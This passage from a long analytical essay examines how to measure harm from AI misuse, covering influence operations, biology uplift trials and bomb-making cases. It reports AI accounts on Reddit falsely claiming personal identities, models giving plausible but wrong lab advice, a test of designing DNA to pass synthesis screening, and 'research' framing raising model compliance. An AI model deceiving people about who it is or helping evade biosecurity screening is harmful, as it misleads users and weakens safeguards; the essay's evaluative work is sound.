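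*After the Vote*, a post-election analysis by Open Measures, which monitors social media, found many fraud rumours but no disruptive offline mobilisation. On Election Day, thousands of accounts boosted reports of power cuts and faulty machines, and speculated that these were deliberate attempts to stop Republicans from voting. The rumours lost much of their force after Trump said he was willing to accept the results. This suggests one prominent person's reaction mattered more than the wording of thousands of posts. However, the monitoring mostly concerned domestic rumours and, unlike the 2016 study, didn't link what people saw to how they voted.

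Covert campaigns may also reach voters through chatbots. Drozdiak describes a concern that foreign states could plant material online to influence the answers AI search tools give. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. But a survey cited by Xinhua suggests that about two in five voters had received election details in an AI search summary. A false claim in such a summary could reach people even if the campaign behind it had no followers, and counts of social media views would not include them.

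### Harm to a few people

An average near zero can hide a large effect on a few people. In the 2016 study, about 15 respondents had most of the exposures, and if the posts had radicalised one of them, the averages would barely have changed. This hardly matters for an election result, because a few converts rarely decide it and the most exposed respondents were already partisans, but it matters a great deal for violence or harassment, where the whole harm can be an injury to one person.

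The same Chinese user's status reports described a wider effort to silence critics of the Communist Party. In one case the operators spread a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone for a living dissident, Jie Lijian. In another they claimed to have used more than 50 fake accounts to attack a pro-Taiwan user and send that person terrorist images. They also claimed that some dissidents had become less active or given up. OpenAI couldn't confirm all of this, but it found public traces of several campaigns.

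Most of the content did not spread widely. One unit counted over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them got more than 300 shares or comments. But a threat only has to reach the person it targets. A content rating might work better than the Breakout Scale here, because a rater can recognise a fake obituary or a terrorist image as cruel without knowing how many people saw it.

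*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 conference paper, also argues that the Breakout Scale works poorly for operations that don't need a large audience. It cites an April 2025 report by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, on a business that used fake personas to promote political narratives for clients. Anthropic called for new ways to evaluate operations that build relationships and join communities instead of trying to go viral.

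Campaigns can also damage trust without persuading anyone. Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian campaign may have had its largest effects by convincing Americans that it had worked. Speculation about interference fed doubts about the legitimacy of Trump's victory, and may have made people more willing to believe claims of fraud in 2020. Their study didn't measure this, but if they're right, exaggerated warnings about a campaign can add to the harm. A rating of the tweets would not capture harm from the public's reaction to them.

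### Campaigns that nobody noticed

Published cases include only the operators that investigators caught and may miss the most skilful ones, which an experiment on Reddit shows is a serious worry. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to argue with people on a debating forum without telling them. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments from 33 accounts. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers contacted them after it had ended. By then, users had given the accounts awards for changing their minds, with reported totals of 6 to 12 per account.

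A severity rating would probably not have exposed these comments. The typical comment was a 226-word argument, and three-quarters of the comments cited outside sources. In 43% of them, the model claimed a personal identity or experience, such as "I work in tech". The deception was about who was writing, and a rater can't detect that from one comment.

Undetected campaigns don't necessarily have large effects. Posts that spread widely attract attention, so the operations that nobody notices may include many that nobody read. But developers see only the operators who use their models, and OpenAI says that China's operations emphasise Chinese models that run on local machines. Detection may also have become harder in the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* reports that the Trump administration had scaled back efforts against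 foreign disinformation, and *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes weaker cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry. A year with few published cases would therefore be weak evidence that there were few campaigns.

### Cheaper posts and bigger audiences

Results from 2016 may not apply if AI makes posts almost free to produce. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook data engineer and whistleblower, told Xinhua that operators can now cheaply produce work of a quality that was impossible in 2016. They can also keep altering a post until a version gets past moderation.

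Fewer than 3 in 1,000 of the Chinese unit's posts get more than 300 shares or comments. At that rate, ten times as many posts would produce at most 1,500 such successes instead of 150, and the rate could fall as more posts compete for the same readers. The Fish Food tweets suggest that the main constraint is finding an audience, which easily produced text does not provide.

AI may help operators build audiences, though. OpenAI reported that one group of Chinese accounts asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms, and for help with reports on how to make fake accounts credible and keep them active. Such requests may be a better early warning than the propaganda itself, yet a script for managing social media accounts would get a very low severity rating. Some preparations may never appear in a developer's logs. OpenAI considered the International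 Burke Institute's small audience less significant than the credible-looking institution behind the posts, which had supposed experts, copied academic work and an index of countries' sovereignty. The operators could expand the institution over time, but they had used ChatGPT mainly to write the promotional posts.

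## Biology trials on paper and in the laboratory

Instructions for a biology experiment have to be correct to work, whereas a false statistic can persuade a voter as well as a true one. Few people can tell whether such instructions are correct by reading them. To measure how much AI-generated text helps, researchers have run trials that grade what people write and trials that test what they make in a laboratory. The two kinds of trial gave very different results in 2025, even though they used many of the same AI models.

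### Graded answers

Two early trials, both published in 2024, assessed written work. The research organisation RAND asked teams to plan a biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet, and experts found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. OpenAI gave written tasks on biological threats to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Accuracy was higher with access to GPT-4, by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

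Later models made a much larger difference. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. The participants worked on problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high for those who could use models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as for those with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy was a little over 17% with the models and about 5% without them, a ratio of about 3.4.

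Novices with models did better than the control group on seven of the eight benchmarks. They also beat experts on three of the four that had expert scores. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with models scored 27.7%, novices without them 5.1% and experts 22.2%. The experts also worked without models and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

The exception was a virology design task for which the researchers gave everyone the published paper that describes the key method. The control group scored 58.2% and the group with models scored 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that, with the paper provided, participants had to read for the answer rather than search for it. If so, much of the models' advantage on other tasks came from finding the right source, and d in the four-factor formula would be small for anyone who already had that source. The evidence is weak because the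 team accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task and some models refused to help with it.

Grading an answer against a key is a much better test than rating how dangerous it looks, but it is still a rating of text, because nobody tried the answers out. At 17% accuracy, about five answers in six were wrong, and the participants often could not tell which. When participants with models said they were completely confident, they scored about 45% on average.

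### Protocols with fatal errors

AI developers run similar trials with experts and report them in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. For the Claude Mythos Preview card, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders used a 96-point rubric that included 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

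Twelve people who used Mythos Preview wrote protocols with an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for ten people who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also wrote significantly better protocols than six people who had only the internet. But the best protocol from either group that used a model had two critical failures, so none of those groups' protocols would have worked if followed exactly.

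Whether four fatal errors are better than seven depends on who is reading. As a simplification, suppose that a reader notices and fixes each error with the same probability q, independently of the others. A protocol with k errors then becomes workable with probability q^k:

| Chance of fixing each error (q) | Seven errors | Four errors | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00001% | 0.01% | 1% |
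| 0.5 | 0.8% | 6% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 48% | 66% | 81% |

(The values of q are invented.) The better protocol is still useless to a reader who catches one error in ten, but it raises the chance of a workable plan by 18 percentage points for a reader who catches nine in ten. The protocol's grade is the same in both cases. Anthropic also emphasises that a significant gap would remain between even a perfect protocol and a successful experiment.

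The groups were small, so a difference of one critical failure between models may mean very little. For example, people who used Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, one fewer than those who used its successor, Opus 4.6. But the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may have helped.

How a model writes can also affect its grade. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model scored 0.77 on an automated virology task, compared with 0.81 for Mythos Preview. The company attributes the drop to responses that were typically shorter and often skipped small steps that the rubric rewards, and it does not think the model had become less capable.

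By September 2026, Anthropic doubted one of its own tests, which checks whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past gene synthesis companies' screening. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the company says the automatic grader may pass designs that would not produce a working virus and reject approaches that might be valid. It plans to stop using the test.

Users' own impressions of how much a model helped are an even poorer guide. In a trial of Mythos 5, Anthropic had five teams of non-experts plan a catastrophic scenario. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes similar results from the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In two exercises, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, but no report had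 yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

These statements are compatible, because a model can help someone finish a plan that doesn't work. Several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic concluded independently that the model helps users most with subjects they know little about. One of them warned that it may seem so partly because people find it hard to recognise errors outside their own field.

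### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial with a physical outcome. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

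The five tasks resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the trial used a type of virus that does not cause disease. Participants received objectives but no instructions and had to work out which materials to use. Staff then tested the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

The main outcome measure was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing the virus. The table shows the results alongside those of the trial on paper.

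| Trial and outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, accuracy across benchmarks | about 17% | about 5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, design task with the key paper supplied | 53.4% | 58.2% |
| Hong and colleagues, cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Hong and colleagues, all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only nine people completed all three tasks, four with models and five without, which is too few to conclude from the last row that the models gave no help or did harm. If two more people with models had succeeded, the completion rate in the model group would have been 7.8% and the comparison would have favoured the models. Active Site, which ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the chance of completing all three tasks is the product of the chances for each. Few people therefore complete all three, so one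 or two lucky participants can change the result.

The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models reducing success by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the control group's observed rate of 6.6%, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%.

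The results for individual tasks are more informative. People with models succeeded at cell culture more often than people without them, but the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and significant (p = 0.025), though leaving out the dropouts could bias that comparison. People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

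Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of some benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. Still, the results as a whole fit a modest benefit better than no benefit.

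The laboratory trial's interval does make a very large effect unlikely. Its upper end is below the 3.4-fold increase in the trial on paper, but that estimate is also uncertain. The interval for the trial on paper extends down to about a 2.4-fold increase, so the two intervals overlap slightly. The comparison is also a little unfair to the laboratory trial, because a high success rate in the control group limits how large the ratio can be. In cell culture, 55.3% of the control group succeeded, so even perfect help could not have raised the rate more than about 1.8-fold.

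The results fell short of expert predictions. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of people to complete the core tasks without models and 27% with them. A trial co-author, writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that o3 had already beaten 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Novices using models did not do similarly well, perhaps because they don't know what to ask and can't recognise a bad answer.

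The participants seem to have noticed some of these problems. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Heavier users of the models did no better at cell culture than lighter users, which suggests that not every extra answer helped, though people who were struggling may also have asked more questions.

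### Wrong advice that looked like expert help

At first, the trial seemed to support the familiar argument that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, or skill gained only by practice. In the first step of the cloning task, which needed no practical skill, participants chose pieces of DNA from a list and a method for joining them. Of the 60 people with models who requested any materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having requested the right ones, but only 12 went on to produce the right DNA. So 44 people seemed to have started with a good plan and failed in the laboratory.

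*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, checked this against the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many people had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination, and another four had the right pieces but used the wrong method. The other 29 made choices that could have worked.

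The overall success rate is the same in both analyses, but the explanation for it changes:

- original count: 56/60 × 12/56 = 93% × 21% = 20%
- reanalysis: 29/60 × 12/29 = 48% × 41% = 20%

In the original count, nearly all the failures happened during the lab work. In the reanalysis, about half of the participants had no chance of success before they began the lab work, because they had made an unworkable choice. If all 60 had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since those who chose badly may also have been worse at the practical work. Practical skill also remained a serious obstacle, as 17 of the 29 people with a workable choice still failed.

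Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues had also noticed that the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for this task. People with models first requested materials sooner than the control group but were no more likely to request the right ones.

The counts in the reanalysis cover only the group with models, so they don't show that models made people worse at choosing. People who relied on web searches may have chosen just as badly. The reanalysis explains why many people failed despite having a model, but it doesn't measure how much the model changed their chances.

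The wrong advice did not look wrong, so someone rating the severity of these conversations would have had to work through the DNA sequences to tell one that led to success from one that wasted weeks. In either case, the rater would have seen a model without safety classifiers give a beginner specific instructions for a step towards making a virus.

*BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a benchmark of cloning plans, describes the same difficulty in newer models. Failed plans typically read as complete and well reasoned, and their mistakes are visible "only to someone who already knows what the experiment demands". The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 27% of the tasks that asked for a full protocol. If all its protocols look equally expert, a rater who can't check them will judge them all workable. The share that would work is probably somewhat higher than 27%, because some protocols failed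 for incomplete documentation rather than bad biology.

Severity therefore depends partly on whether the text is correct, which is easy to miss. Judge models often fail to account for correctness too, as Li and colleagues found with deliberately broken procedures. Incorrect instructions may even have a negative d if they lead someone away from a source that would have helped.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but misleading answers could deter misuse better than refusals, because a determined user who is refused will know to look elsewhere. A rater would probably call the misleading answer dangerous and the refusal safe. If the suggestion is right, the response rated dangerous would deter a would-be attacker more than the one rated safe. Developers would still have good reason not to adopt the idea widely, since an honest student who asked the same question would get the same false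 answer.

### Better models, same ratings

Developers can fix a chatbot's wrong advice, but a chatbot cannot easily give a novice manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found. The mid-2025 models also handled badly written prompts much worse than the 2026 models, and beginners write many such prompts. The researchers conclude that a new trial could find more uplift.

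Severity ratings may not reflect such progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's protocols all look expert and receive the top rating, but only 20% of them work. A year later, a new model's protocols look the same and receive the same rating, but 80% of them work. The rating was too high for the old model and is much closer to right for the new one. Evidence that ratings exaggerated the danger of 2025 models is therefore a poor reason to discount the same ratings for later models.

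Progress since then has been uneven. GPT-6 Astra's 27% success rate is far from reliable, but with ten attempts at each protocol task in *BenchBench-Cloning*, it solved 36 of the 50 (72%) at least once. Someone who could recognise the correct protocol among the ten would have a workable one for 72% of the tasks, compared with about 27% for someone who picked at random.

Scores can also be too low. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested whether a language model could write scripts for a laboratory robot that assembles DNA. All three real experiments worked, a higher success rate than the model achieved in simulation. In the real runs, the model received the software's error messages and corrected its script until no such errors remained, which usually took only one correction. In the simulated tests, it had not always checked its work thoroughly.

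There were only three runs, and the procedure is routine. But the robot made manual skill unnecessary, and the error messages caught some mistakes that a beginner couldn't have found. If equipment like this became common, it would reduce both of the obstacles that stopped people in the cloning task. A rater who saw only the first draft of the script, with its mistakes, might have considered it useless.

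An average benchmark score can hide the progress that matters most. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real risks. Mowshowitz has a related concern about Anthropic's expert exercises, where each new model does modestly better than the last. He expects a sudden jump in the models' abilities at some point, and he is not convinced that the exercises will reveal it in advance.

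### Experts as the greater concern

Trials with novices may be testing the wrong people. A trained biologist needs the model's help with only a few steps and can discard its errors, while a beginner has to learn everything from the model and cannot tell good advice from bad. In the table of fatal errors, a reader who fixes 90% of the errors gains far more from a better protocol than one who fixes 10%.

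Anthropic found that Mythos 5 gave more capable help on scientific tasks in chemistry to users with more expertise, although non-experts also did significantly better with it than with the internet alone. In the trials of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while those who didn't carried the errors forward. The model's early plans were optimistic, and it readily revised them when someone objected. Two people could therefore start with the same text and end up with plans of very different quality.

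The number of people who try also matters. In the same table, reducing the errors from seven to four raises the best reader's chance of success by 18 percentage points and the middle reader's by about 5.5. Just over three times as many middle readers as experts would therefore produce the same total gain. Among readers who fix only one error in ten, it would take roughly 1,800 times as many. If the errors behave as the simple formula assumes, a modest amount of training could matter more than a large number of beginners. Experts may also have colleagues they can ask, which would make their d smaller than the table implies.

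Models may also make the two groups harder to tell apart. Anthropic had six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in language models, use Mythos 5 to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams with a general microbiologist did better than all three teams with a plant disease specialist. In a later Anthropic exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. Because each exercise had only five or six teams, these results don't contradict each other.

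Speed is another form of uplift. The graders estimated that the plans in the Mythos 5 exercise would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and the teams took 16 hours. For the four-factor formula, the time saved matters most if the longer timeline would have stopped a team. An expert team that would have succeeded anyway finishes sooner, which gives the authorities less time to notice, but its chance of success may hardly change. That chance rises much more for a team that would otherwise have run out of money or patience.

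All these expert trials end with a graded document. The co-author writing for METR argues that researchers should start testing designs for better expert trials now, and expects such trials to be much harder to run. Teams of experts are harder to recruit than students, success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure, and dangerous subjects need stricter oversight. Experts are therefore the hardest group to study in a laboratory, although a good text probably helps them most.

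### From uplift to harm

Even a physical trial measures only some of the steps to an attack. Participants in the laboratory trial had a fully equipped workplace and did not have to acquire the materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues say that the results therefore cannot show whether the participants could have set up a laboratory on their own. The trial also provides no evidence about a, the share of people who would try, because its volunteers were being paid to learn harmless techniques.

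Other features of the trial may have made the models look less useful than they could be. It lasted eight weeks, while a determined person could spend a year learning to use the models well. Participants were not allowed to study at home, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a photograph, which a model can use to help diagnose a problem. In a post for METR, the co-author concedes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI in real conditions.

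The choice of control group also limits what a developer can learn. Denying the control group all AI tools shows how much models help compared with having no AI. But anyone who can't use a new model in 2026 can use an older one, so the added harm from one more release is smaller. The comparison of Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 is more useful to a developer deciding whether to release a model, although it compares only documents.

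Estimating how much uplift would raise the risk of an outbreak depends on judgement. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a repeat of the laboratory trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. It makes sense that the increase in risk is smaller than the uplift, because some outbreaks would not involve a novice with a chatbot, and laboratory skill is only one of the obstacles. No data exist to check the forecast, so even a large and well-measured effect in the laboratory would leave the size of the added risk uncertain.

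Physical trials are also slow. A team of four spent more than a year on the laboratory trial, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Its cost of $1.9 million was not unusually high, since one leading biology benchmark cost $2.9 million according to the same post for METR. The post's author proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that developers apply to each new model in between. If a trial showed that the benchmark results had understated the danger, the developer could tighten its safeguards. This would not work for open models, because a developer cannot withdraw them once they are released.

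## Bomb-making information that was already public

Publishers have sold instructions for using explosives for over a century, and a government can't recall books that people have already bought. Almost any rater would give such instructions a high severity score, but a chatbot that repeats what anyone can read in a library may add little to the danger.

### What the US government found in 1997

In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed banning people from sharing bomb-making information if they intended or knew that it would probably be used in a crime. Congress ordered a study instead. In its report, the US Department of Justice (1997) concluded that anyone who wanted detailed instructions could easily get them. A quick search of the Library of Congress found at least 50 publications largely devoted to the subject. Useful material also appeared in books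 for soldiers, engineers and farmers, including a 1918 guide to clearing rocks from land. A member of the study committee found the titles of more than 110 texts on a single website.

Some of the material looked harmless. In 1993 Reader's Digest described the bombs that had killed a federal judge and a lawyer. A suspect in a later case in Topeka, Kansas, admitted building his devices from the article. A severity rater would probably have treated the article as ordinary crime reporting.

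Between 1985 and June 1996, investigators of at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings recovered literature that the suspects had found on the internet. In many other cases they found printed manuals. The department accepted that it sometimes had no hard evidence that a suspect had used such a text, but it considered possession strong circumstantial evidence. Inferring use from possession is reasonable, but possession doesn't show what the suspects would have done without the text, or how many other bombers managed without one. An FBI survey found that bombings increased almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994, but the department had "no empirical data" on how much of the increase, if any, came from easier access to information.

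In another case from the report, the most alarming information had the least effect. Since 1970 the department had learned of about 117 threats to detonate nuclear devices, and around half came with sketches or descriptions from public sources, including thrillers. As far as the department knew, nobody had built a working nuclear device from published information. In the four-factor formula, m was enormous, but d was close to zero because the text provided so little of what a builder needed.

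According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online*, the law that Congress eventually passed bans instruction in making or using bombs when the instructor intends it to serve a federal crime of violence, or knows that someone else intends to use it for one. The law does not ban the texts themselves, so a court has to consider the people involved, whom a severity rater usually can't see.

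### Las Vegas and Palm Springs

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Green Beret, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which left seven people with minor injuries, according to The News International. Fortune (2025) reports that he used ChatGPT to look for information on explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. A news story in the AI Incident Database adds that he asked how to detonate explosives and where he could legally buy guns, explosive material and fireworks along his route.

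OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had "responded with information already publicly available on the internet" and had warned against harmful or illegal activities. Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) reported that experts disagreed about whether the chatbot's role was a reason for concern about AI safety. Livelsberger's questions don't show whether he relied on any of the answers, and as a special forces soldier he may already have known more about explosives than most people. A rater would give a high score to an answer about detonation and a very low one to an answer about Arizona's fireworks laws, though either could have helped him.

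The other attack was on a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025. Guy Edward Bartkus, who believed people should not be born without their consent, died when he detonated a car bomb there. The explosion injured other people and gutted the clinic but damaged no embryos (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025, *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs*).

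Prosecutors then charged another man, Daniel Park, with helping him. The US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* sets out the allegations. Records from "an AI chat application", which the announcement doesn't name, show that on about 22 January Bartkus researched how to make powerful explosions. Park had already sent him roughly 180 pounds of a chemical used in explosives. Three days after that research, Park arrived for a two-week stay, and the two men spent time "running experiments" in Bartkus's room and garage. Days before the attack, Park paid for another 90 pounds of the chemical.

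Park died in custody in June 2025, according to Cliffipedia's *2025 Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing*, so these allegations will never be tested at trial. Even if they are all true, the chatbot's answer was at most one of several sources of help, because Bartkus also had a partner, a supply of materials and a place to experiment during the nearly four months between the recorded chat and the bombing.

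### Later cases

These attacks were early examples of a pattern that is now common. *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (2026), an analysis by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), counts at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. Such a count shows how often plotters use the technology, but it would rise as chatbots became more widely used even if the answers were useless to plotters.

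The most detailed evidence comes from Nigeria, where the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich interviewed 27 former members of the armed group Boko Haram. They described using chatbots to design explosive devices, repair weapons and review attacks, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. One said AI advice had made the group's bombs more powerful. Non-experts often misjudge how much a model has helped them, as the biology exercises showed, but a fighter who has seen the bombs explode has better evidence than someone who has only written a plan.

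Still, the study doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. Foreign jihadists also came to the camps to train commanders in using AI, and Juelich says AI know-how spreads through routes that have long spread weapons skills. So if the chatbots had refused to help, human instructors might have provided some of the same gains.

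In another case, a British court heard that AI had encouraged Charles Thomson, a "doomsday prepper" who made an explosive device, according to Talker News' *Is ChatGPT to blame for doomsday dude building a bomb?* (2026). Police evacuated 80 properties when they raided his flat. Unlike instructions, encouragement affects whether someone acts (a) rather than how likely they are to succeed (d).

### The argument from availability

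OpenAI did not say that its answers in the Las Vegas case made no difference, but its statement suggests an argument for that conclusion:

1. The content is available elsewhere.
2. The person would have found it there.
3. Therefore, the chatbot's output added no harm.

The conclusion doesn't follow without two further assumptions: that the other source would have served the person equally well, and that the convenience of the chatbot did not affect whether they tried at all. A simple formula, which ignores the chance of succeeding without any instructions, shows what has to be true:

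d = p − f × s

- p is the person's chance of success with the chatbot's answer.
- f is the chance that, without it, they would find another source and keep going.
- s is their chance of success with that other source.

The argument holds only if d is zero, which means p must equal f × s. Evidence that the information is public shows only that f is greater than zero.

The 1997 study is strong evidence that instructions are available, and the internet is much larger now. But a searcher finds bad instructions along with good ones. The US Department of Justice quoted a member of an online discussion group who had followed a posted recipe and complained that he "nearly blew my arms off". If most public recipes are wrong or dangerous to the person using them, correct instructions are harder to find than the number of texts suggests. A former Boko Haram fighter made the same point in the Washington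 Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026): "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy."

A model can also combine several sources, adapt them to the user's situation and help find out what went wrong. Adam Hadley, who runs the online watchdog Tech Against Terrorism, contrasts a bomb-making manual with a "bomb-making coach" in DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026). That comparison is fair only if the chatbot gives competent advice. In the biology laboratory trial, chatbots gave many novices confident but wrong advice. Nobody has published a comparable trial for explosives, so it isn't clear whether p is generally higher than s.

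The assumption that someone would have found the information anyway is most plausible for a determined person. Bartkus had nearly four months after the recorded chat, while Livelsberger asked his questions only days before the explosion. Many other people have only a passing interest and little patience. The table below uses invented numbers to compare determined people with casual ones.

| | Determined person | Half-hearted person |
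|---|---|---|
| Finds another source and keeps going (f) | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Succeeds with that source (s) | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Succeeds with the chatbot (p) | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Added chance of success (d) | 0.015 | 0.026 |

A half-hearted person is much less likely to succeed than a determined one, but the chatbot raises their chance more because they would probably have given up without it. Most attackers the police later identify are people who did not give up. Studying only their cases would therefore make the argument that the information was already public look stronger than it is for everyone who asks.

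The terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin proposes that violent extremists typically adopt technologies that are cheap, easy to get and simple to use. If she is right, a tool's convenience can matter even when the tool offers nothing new. However, Broekaret and Clarke, who describe her theory in an analysis of Islamic State's use of AI, consider the debate about what drives terrorist innovation unsettled.

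How quickly someone learns to make a weapon can also matter, even if they would have succeeded eventually. The FBI arrested an Oklahoma group in 1995 while its members were still working from manuals. It also arrested a Minnesota group whose members had learned from a mail-order pamphlet how to make a poison but were still discussing targets. If either group had moved faster, the FBI might not have had time to stop it.

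The argument also becomes a problem when every source uses it. Suppose ten websites carry the same instructions. Each owner can truthfully say that removing one copy would change nothing, but removing all ten might stop somebody. The argument can therefore be right about one chatbot's answer but wrong about chatbots as a group. It also gives each developer little reason to be the first to refuse. According to Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*, open models without their safety controls complied with almost every request in its tests, so another chatbot's refusal will not stop a person who knows how to get such a model.

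### Materials and nerve

A defender of the argument can concede all this and reply that information was never the main obstacle, because a bomber also needs materials, a place to work and the will to kill. The Palm Springs case fits this reply well, since Park allegedly provided about 270 pounds of chemicals and the men ran experiments together. Congress seems to have thought similarly in 1996. According to a US Department of the Treasury progress report, the law that ordered the study of bomb-making information also ordered one on controlling the chemicals used in explosives.

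Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that AI may give attackers more information faster but is unlikely to make their attacks more successful. Dass expects more attacks to involve AI but doesn't expect AI to cause more attacks. This seems the best reading of the evidence on bomb-making instructions, since millions of people have been able to read them for decades and very few have built a bomb.

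The reply is weaker for chatbots than for books, though. Some of the texts in the 1997 study named shops or listed suppliers, but a book can't fit that advice to one reader's plans. Livelsberger asked ChatGPT where he could buy what he wanted along his route. A chatbot can also respond to what its user says. Emily Klein, who works for the anti-extremism organisation Moonshot, told DW that AI may speed up a person's progress towards violence by validating grievances, though she sees no clear evidence that it creates more terrorists. If the real obstacles are getting materials and finding the nerve to act, the most harmful answers may be sympathy and advice on where to buy things. A rater would score both as less severe than instructions the user could have found in a library.

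Refusals show a similar pattern. In Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, 27 models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons or getting firearms. Knives are far easier to get than bomb materials, but few people need a chatbot to explain how to use a knife, so refusing more requests about knives might prevent little harm.

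Of more than 2,300 requests in the benchmark, 32% produced "genuinely usable" information, and the share rose to 42% when the researchers said that they needed it for research. Tech Against Terrorism calls this "usable uplift", but the test only graded text and had no control group with a search engine, so it cannot show whether the models improved anyone's chances. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, has a similar limitation. Its investigators used common AI platforms to create what the office calls viable attack plans, but they might have managed this without AI. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) lists the chatbots they tested as Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini.

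### The marginal-risk framework

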